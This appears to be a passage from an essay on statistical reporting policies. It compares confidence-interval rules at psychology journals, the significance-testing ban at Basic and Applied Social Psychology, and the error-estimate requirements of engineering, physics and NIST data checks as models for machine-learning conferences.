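The share of articles with confidence intervals rose by 42 percentage points at *Psychological Science* and by 26 at a journal that had not changed its rules. The 16-point difference is a better estimate of the policy's effect. *Psychological Science* also required authors to explain their sample sizes, and the share of articles that did so rose by 38 points. It rose just as much at the other journal, so the comparison shows no effect from that requirement.

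Giofrè and colleagues did not report an interval for any of these changes because they had examined every article, not a sample. That is reasonable for describing what those two journals printed, but an editor who wants to know what to expect from a similar policy elsewhere needs some idea of the uncertainty. If the articles count as a sample of what the journals might have published, the 95% interval for the 16 points is roughly plus or minus 16, so the policy may have added anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 points.

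The design is also correlational, as Giofrè and colleagues acknowledge. With only one year of data from before the change, nobody can tell whether the two journals' trends already differed. The policy may have affected the comparison journal too, since the two publish similar research and probably share some authors. In that case, 16 points would be an underestimate. Cumming, whose tutorial the journal recommended, was also one of the evaluators, although checking whether an article contains an interval takes little judgement.

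The increase lasted after an interim editor replaced Eich in July 2015. In *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors’ reporting of statistics*, Giofrè, Boedker and colleagues (2022) repeated the count for 2016 to 2020. Each year, 67% to 79% of the articles in *Psychological Science* had intervals, compared with 49% to 60% at the other journal. The practice therefore did not depend on the person who had introduced it. The guidelines stayed much the same under the new editors, whereas the policy at *Memory & Cognition* ended when Loftus left. Psychologists in general had also become more used to intervals by then, although most of the increase had happened by 2015. About a quarter of the articles in 2020 still had no interval.

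Far fewer authors discussed their intervals. The evaluators counted any explicit use of an interval to interpret the results, such as a remark on its width or a comparison with another interval. At *Psychological Science*, 2% of articles did this in 2013, 6% in 2015 and 7% in 2020. More than 90% of the articles still reported p-values every year.

The published percentages for 2016 to 2020 correspond to 516 articles with intervals at *Psychological Science*, of which at most 38 (7%) discussed them. At the comparison journal, at most 39 of 324 (12%) did. The journal that promoted intervals therefore published more articles with them, but those articles were no more likely to discuss them. The evaluators concede that their count may be too strict, because it would miss an author who saw a wide interval and wrote a more cautious conclusion without mentioning the interval. This probably does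 not explain most of the gap between reporting intervals and discussing them, since nearly every article still relied on p-values.

Authors can also adopt a bad statistic quickly if a leading journal recommends it. In 2005 *Psychological Science* endorsed p-rep, a new measure meant to estimate the probability that repeating an experiment would find an effect in the same direction. Most of the journal's authors used it, then abandoned it after heavy criticism. This is another reason for a conference to require the underlying numbers and only offer guidance on which formula to use.

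### The ban at *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*

David Trafimow and Michael Marks, the editors of *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, went much further in February 2015. Before publication, authors would "have to remove all vestiges" of significance testing, including p-values and statements about significant differences. The editors also banned confidence intervals, because a 95% interval does not give the probability that the true value lies inside it. They would consider Bayesian methods case by case. Authors had to provide "strong descriptive statistics, including effect sizes". The editors encouraged larger samples, because sampling error is less of a problem in them.

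Fricker and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, examined the 31 papers the journal published in 2016. They skipped 2015 because many of that year's papers seemed to follow the old practices. Seven papers described their results with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A reader who knows the group sizes n₁ and n₂ can test such a result by calculating

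t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The square root is approximately the standard error of d when the effect is small, so a determined reader could sometimes estimate the uncertainty despite the ban. For 59 of the 64 effects, however, the papers gave only the total number of participants, so Fricker and colleagues had to assume that the groups were equal in size.

Half of the 64 effects were not significant at the 5% level. An honest paper can report an uncertain effect, but some authors drew stronger conclusions than their results supported. In one study, students who received a short psychological intervention got grades 0.24 standard deviations higher than the others. The p-value was 0.064, which implies a 95% interval of about 0.24 plus or minus 0.25, so the true effect could have been zero or twice as large as measured. The authors described the difference correctly at first, but later wrote that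 the findings further supported the idea that such interventions "can yield significant effects in educational contexts".

A paper on social protest is a clearer example because it printed standard errors, without which Fricker and colleagues could not have checked which of its estimates were significant. Its title stated that the effect of reading about a protest depended on how strongly people identified with the protesters. The estimate for this was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, for an interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.26. The paper's chart showed only the part of the scale from 3.0 to 3.8, which made the effect look bigger. Of the paper's 20 estimates, 13 were not significant, and the text described at least five of those as if they were real effects.

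Fricker and colleagues conclude that the ban seems to let authors make poorly supported claims. Their examples show that overstatement happened under the ban, but not that the ban caused it. They did not examine papers from before 2015, and psychologists also overstated results when they used p-values. They judged most claims by the 5% threshold, which the editors reject. To measure the ban's effect, someone would have to score papers from before and after it, at this journal and a similar one, without knowing each paper's period.

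Fricker and colleagues noticed that authors' first descriptions of their results mostly agreed with what a significance test would have shown. They suspect that some authors ran the usual tests and deleted them before publication. If so, these authors still relied on the tests, and the ban only kept readers from seeing them. This resembles the machine-learning paper that used three seeds per method but left out the standard deviation.

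The advice to use larger samples was also too vague to replace an interval. With two equal groups, a study needs about 1,540 participants in total to measure a small effect to within 0.1 standard deviations. The two protest experiments had 128 and 142. In the journal's research papers, 43 of the 47 studies relied on students or on volunteers from an online marketplace, a problem that larger samples would not have solved. An interval does not account for that source of error either, but it would at least have shown which studies were too small.

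### How researchers read intervals

Trafimow and Marks were right that many people misunderstand intervals. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology whether six statements about a 95% interval were true. One was that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying between the two limits. All six were false under the strict definition, and someone guessing at random would accept three on average. The researchers accepted an average of 3.45, and first-year students who had never studied statistical inference accepted 3.51.

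Miller and Ulrich questioned the result in 2015, suggesting that respondents might have understood the statements in an unusual but correct way. For example, someone might accept the statement about a 95% probability while thinking of the procedure rather than the one interval. Morey and colleagues stood by their original conclusion in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015). Later critics argued that the survey's design might have produced the result. Because every statement was false, a respondent who tended to agree with plausible sentences would have looked as confused as one who misunderstood intervals. A survey that mixed true and false statements could have separated the two. The study is good evidence that researchers do not use the strict definition, but weaker evidence that they draw bad conclusions from intervals.

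The best-known mistake, reading a confidence interval as a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, may also do little harm. When a reader has no strong reason to expect one value over another, the range that does have that probability is often almost the same as the confidence interval. For the model that solved 14 of 15 exam problems, that range was 70% to 98% and the confidence interval was 70% to 99%. The mistake matters more when the reader has good reason beforehand to doubt a result, such as an apparent 10-point gain from a trivial change to a model.

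Misreading a chart is more serious, because it can change which model a reader thinks is better. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust two averages, shown with error bars, until the difference was just significant at the 5% level. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance. They did not adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals, or recognize that it matters whether the two averages come from the same people.

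The right answer depends on both. For two independent averages with equal standard errors to differ significantly at the 5% level, bars of one standard error must be separated by a gap of about 0.8 standard errors, whereas 95% bars can overlap, as in the AlterNet example. With an interval around the difference itself, readers could simply check whether it includes zero.

A conference could also ask authors to include the interval in the sentence that states their main claim. For the two models in the first example, which scored 82% and 80% on the same 1,000 questions, that sentence would be "Model A's accuracy is 2 points higher than model B's, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 3.75 points." A reviewer with little statistical training could check for that sentence. None of the three psychology policies required this, so nobody knows whether it would make authors reason more carefully or whether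 they would just copy standard wording.

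## Physics and engineering journals that require uncertainty estimates

Since the early 1990s, some engineering journals have refused papers that lack an error estimate. This policy is the closest precedent for the rule Steinbach and colleagues suggested. These journals mostly publish physical measurements or computer calculations. Repeating a measurement or calculation can fail to reveal most of its error, because a badly calibrated thermometer or a crude calculation gives much the same wrong answer every time.

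### Grid refinement at the *Journal of Fluids Engineering*

Many papers in the *Journal of Fluids Engineering*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), report simulations of air or water flow. The simulation programs divide the space into a grid of cells and calculate an approximate velocity and pressure for each. Smaller cells usually give a more accurate answer but take more computing. A single run doesn't show how much the answer would change on a finer grid.

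The *Journal of Fluids Engineering* first published its *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* in 1986 (Roache, Ghia and White) and revised it in 1993. Under the revised policy, the journal "will not consider any paper" on the numerical solution of a flow problem that fails to address "systematic truncation error testing and accuracy estimation". Authors must run the calculation at significantly different resolutions or estimate the error in some comparable way. They must also use a method that is at least second-order accurate, which means that on a fine enough grid, halving the cell size cuts the error to about a quarter or less. "Reasonable agreement" with an experiment is not enough to justify a calculation on a single grid, especially if the author could adjust the model to fit.

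Unlike NeurIPS, the journal does not accept effort or computing time as a reason for not complying. The editors conceded that a thorough study could take great effort and that engineers would go on using single grids in practice, but they did not want such work in an archival journal. They also argued that cheap workstations were now fast enough to make the requirement reasonable. Authors who use commercial software must also comply, because the journal's later *Guidelines for Use of Commercial Software and Diagnostics in Articles* supplement the accuracy rules without replacing them.

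In 2008 the journal added a procedure with a worked example. In the example, water or air flows over a step, separates from the floor and reattaches further downstream. A program calculated the distance to the reattachment point, in step heights, on three grids.

| Grid | Cells | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4,500 | 5.863 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 5.972 |
| Fine | 18,000 | 6.063 |

The answer is still rising, but by less each time. The procedure assumes that the error is proportional to hᵖ, where h is the cell size, and uses the three answers to find p. Here p is 1.53. With f₁ for the fine-grid answer, f₂ for the medium-grid answer and r for the ratio of their cell sizes (1.5), the uncertainty is

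1.25 × |f₁ − f₂| / ( |f₁| × (rᵖ − 1) ) = 2.2%.

The 1.25 is a safety margin. Without it, the formula gives the distance from the fine-grid answer to the value expected on an infinitely fine grid, about 6.17. An author with only two grids would have to guess p. Guessing 2, the nominal value for a second-order method, would give 1.5% and make the answer look more accurate than it is.

Together, the two extra grids have only about 70% as many cells as the fine grid, so the check adds less computation than a second full run would. The check relies on numerical theory, which predicts how the error shrinks as the cells get smaller. Machine-learning researchers can't save computation in quite this way, because no comparable theory predicts how much a large model will vary between seeds from the variation in small models.

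The method can also fail. In one of the journal's examples, a smooth flow at 22 points, the answers at 80% of the points rose and fell as the grid became finer instead of settling steadily. The procedure then uses an average p for all the points. The 2.2% also does not cover errors in the equations used to represent turbulence, which a finer grid would not fix.

Under the 2008 procedure, reviewers will not challenge the choice of method if authors use the recommended one. Authors who use another method have to persuade the reviewers that it is adequate. A conference could adopt this rule, which gives inexperienced authors a safe option without making one formula compulsory. For language-model benchmarks, the conference would have to attach conditions, since the basic binomial formula should not be safe from challenge when questions share a passage.

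The idea spread to the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Under its *Editorial Policy Statement on Numerical and Experimental Accuracy*, AIAA journals have, since January 1994, refused numerical and experimental papers that do not adequately address accuracy. Neither publisher appears to have released figures on how many papers it has rejected or how many published papers comply. Researchers have tested the recommended formula on several hundred flow calculations, but those tests measure how well the formula works, not whether authors use it. Shyy and Sindir (1994), a two-page comment on the 1993 policy, has only five citations, so the rule does not seem to have caused a long public dispute.

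### Precision and bias in measurements

For experiments, ASME has a separate rule, *Policy on Reporting Uncertainties in Experimental Measurements & Results*, which originated at the *Journal of Fluids Engineering*. Authors have to estimate two quantities. The precision limit P covers random scatter, such as small changes in flow rate during a test. The bias limit B covers errors that stay the same from one reading to the next, such as a pressure gauge that always reads slightly high. Both are 95% estimates, and the total uncertainty is

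U = √(B² + P²).

ASME's rule is "All reported data must show uncertainty estimates." Every table must include estimates, and every figure with new data must have them on the chart or in the caption, so discussing possible errors in the text is not enough. ASME also prefers authors to compare the scatter they observed in repeated trials with the scatter they expected, which can reveal that an error bar is too short.

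Most error bars in machine learning cover only P. The model with 90% accuracy on 3,925 photographs had a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.94 points. If people mislabelled some of the photographs and this could shift the score by up to 2 points, the total uncertainty would be √(0.94² + 2²), or plus or minus 2.2 points. Using four times as many photographs, labelled in the same way, would reduce it only to 2.05. An author who made this calculation would know to spend money on checking labels rather than on adding photographs.

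The rule partly answers the complaint, made in the 2025 dispute, that systematic error matters more than sampling error, because authors can report both. But while they can calculate P from repeated readings, they have to estimate B by judgement, so B will omit any source of bias they have overlooked.

### Theoretical calculations at *Physical Review A*

*Physical Review A* publishes research on atoms, molecules and light. By 2011 its editors would usually have rejected a laboratory measurement without a detailed discussion of uncertainty, but theorists often submitted calculated values without any. An editorial that year set a policy that theoretical papers should include uncertainty estimates "whenever practicable" (quoted in Braams 2014).

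*Uncertainty Quantification in calculations of molecular processes* (Tennyson, 2016) quotes more of the editorial. The editors pointed out that without error bars, nobody can tell whether a bump in a curve is a real physical effect. They wanted the strictest standards for papers claiming high accuracy, especially benchmark results that other researchers would use as reference data. A theorist exploring a new idea with a rough calculation therefore has more freedom than one publishing a table of values for others to rely on. Machine-learning conferences could similarly distinguish a paper that introduces an unusual method from one that claims the best score on a benchmark.

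Gordon Drake, who worked on the journal, gives a further reason in *Uncertainty Estimates for Atomic Structure Calculations* (2016). Large databases employed professional evaluators to judge the accuracy of published values. Drake argues that authors are better placed to do this because they have unpublished information on how much their results depend on the calculation's settings.

Drake recommends several ways to estimate uncertainty, such as adding terms until the result settles, comparing different methods, and working out the likely size of what the calculation omits. These give estimates, not guaranteed limits. Drake's table of calculations for the helium atom shows this, because later work found the atom's energy precisely enough to check the earlier claims. Drake's 2002 value was off by about a sixth of its stated uncertainty, while a value another team published in 1995 was off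 by nearly twice its stated uncertainty.

Comparing methods can also be misleading if they share an assumption. In Tennyson's example of collisions between electrons and a hydrogen ion, two methods applied to the same simplified model of the ion put a feature of the collision at 9.1 and 9.12 electronvolts, while a fuller model put it at 8.74. Taking the gap between the first two values as the uncertainty would have underestimated it by a factor of almost 20. Similarly, five training runs on the same flawed dataset can agree just as closely despite the flaw.

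The only evidence of compliance comes from specialists' impressions. In December 2016, Tennyson called uncertainty estimates "still not the norm" in calculations of molecular structure, where theorists usually just compared their results with experiments. Such agreement can be luck, because errors sometimes cancel. The review *Uncertainty Estimates for Theoretical Atomic and Molecular Data* (Chung et al., 2016) was slightly more hopeful and described growing acceptance of estimates for benchmark calculations. Both were describing the whole field rather than this journal, and nobody seems to have counted the journal's papers with estimates before and after 2011. The words "whenever practicable" would make such a count difficult, since someone would have to judge whether each paper without estimates could reasonably have included them.

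### Data checks by NIST

Under the policies above, authors estimate the uncertainty and ordinary reviewers judge the estimates. Five journals that publish thermophysical data, such as the boiling points and densities of chemicals, added a specialist check. These journals publish about 80% of such data, which engineers use to design chemical plants. *Improvement of Quality in Publication of Experimental Thermophysical Property Data* (Chirico, Frenkel and colleagues, 2013) describes how the journals and the US standards institute NIST developed the system over ten years.

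In 1972 an international body of chemists recommended that authors report enough information for readers to judge the uncertainty of their results, but authors largely ignored the recommendation because nobody enforced it. NIST staff later reviewed about 600 papers from 1940 to 2001 that reported critical temperatures (above which a substance no longer has separate liquid and gas phases) and found only one with an uncertainty analysis that considered every source of error.

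NIST and the journals tried the check at three different points.

| Period | When NIST checked the data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| From 2003 | After acceptance | Corrections appeared months later, and in some cases up to three years later |
| From 2009 | Before peer review | Staff worked repeatedly on papers that the journals then rejected, and authors left many problems unfixed |
| From 2011 | After peer review but before final acceptance | Authors were highly motivated to make corrections, and only rarely was a problem unfixable |

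Under the third arrangement, undergraduates studying chemistry and chemical engineering entered the numbers from each paper into NIST's software. NIST professionals checked their work, and another program compared the new values with a database of 4.9 million earlier measurements and with the laws of thermodynamics. NIST then sent a report to the journal's editor, who made the decision. The scheme covered about 800 published papers a year, or 40% of what the five journals published. It excluded polymers and some other materials.

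About a third of the papers had significant problems even though they had passed peer review. The most common problem was a missing or grossly underestimated uncertainty. One paper gave an uncertainty of 0.01 kilopascals for its pressures, but the points on its chart scattered by about 2 kilopascals, 200 times as much. The authors corrected the uncertainty and the journal accepted the paper.

Bias, unlike scatter, may not show up on a chart. Chirico and colleagues illustrate this with the density of a liquid. A manufacturer may advertise an instrument as accurate to about 0.0005%, and authors often report that figure as the uncertainty of their result. But if the sample is only 99% pure and the impurity's density differs by 10%, the result could be wrong by about 0.1%, or 200 times the reported uncertainty. Repeating the measurement on the same sample would not reveal this error.

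This evidence comes from the people who ran the scheme. They count the problems they found but do not report how often they raised a false alarm, and no outside team appears to have compared the published papers with similar ones that skipped the check. NIST's *Current State of Thermophysical Property Measurements and Reporting in Scientific Publications* (2019) reports that authors typically fixed the problems identified, and that papers in other journals generally had more problems. The journals in the scheme may also have attracted better papers, so the scheme may not explain all of the difference.

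The same update found fixable problems in up to half of the manuscripts. The earlier figure of a third used a narrower definition, so the increase does not prove that papers had got worse. The finding still suggests that the checks fixed individual papers but did not lead authors to avoid the problems.

Readers and reviewers can't assume that a short error bar means good data. AIChE's *Report Experimental Data Effectively* (2022), an article for chemical engineers, warns that more accurate measurements commonly have larger stated uncertainties, because careful authors include more sources of error. In one comparison, a team that claimed an uncertainty of 1% agreed well with 44 sets of measurements, while a team that claimed 0.004% to 0.007% was far off.

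Measurements still often disagree by more than their stated uncertainties. Diky, Altamash and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Research Opportunities in Chemical Thermodynamics, Thermophysics, and Materials Property Science*, list 619 unresolved cases in which measurements conflict with each other or with theory, generally by more than three times their combined uncertainty. The list draws on data from many journals, so it does not measure how well the NIST checks worked.

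### Specialist checkers for machine learning

Chirico and colleagues do not blame reviewers for missing these errors. Reviewers have little time, and most produce data but seldom use other people's, so they have little reason to work through long tables. Machine-learning reviewers are in much the same position, which is another reason for a conference to have trained assistants check the numbers.

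NIST's experience suggests that it is better to check papers after reviewers have recommended acceptance. Checking at submission, which desk rejection requires, would repeat the mistake of 2009 on a larger scale, because most of the papers checked would be rejected anyway. Even if NeurIPS checked only accepted papers, it would have nearly seven times as many to check as NIST's scheme covered in a year.

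Simple data files would help. NIST at first asked authors to enter their own data with awkward specialist software that could handle more than a hundred properties. Few did, and most of the files they sent needed extensive repair. Chirico and colleagues contrast this with the successful databases of crystal structures, which handle only one kind of result. The item-by-item files suggested earlier would be closer to the crystal databases, since every paper that reports accuracy would use the same format.

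Checkers could compare a machine learning paper's scores for older methods with earlier published scores, even though a new method has no earlier measurements and there are no laws of thermodynamics to check a score against. One paper submitted to the five journals reported densities for many new mixtures containing acetone. Earlier measurements of pure acetone agreed to within 0.2%, but the paper's own values differed from them by up to 0.8%, despite a claimed uncertainty of less than 0.1%. The journal rejected the paper because an instrument that gave inaccurate densities for acetone could not be trusted for the mixtures.

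A machine-learning paper often reruns a well-known model for comparison in the same way. If ten earlier papers measured that model at about 80% on a benchmark and a new paper reports 74%, the checker should ask why before accepting the new method's 79% as an improvement. The authors may have tuned the old model badly or used different test data. A database of earlier scores could reveal these problems, which five seeds and a correctly calculated interval would miss. The database would not help when authors copy the old model's score from another paper, because a copied score gives the checker no information about their own experiment.
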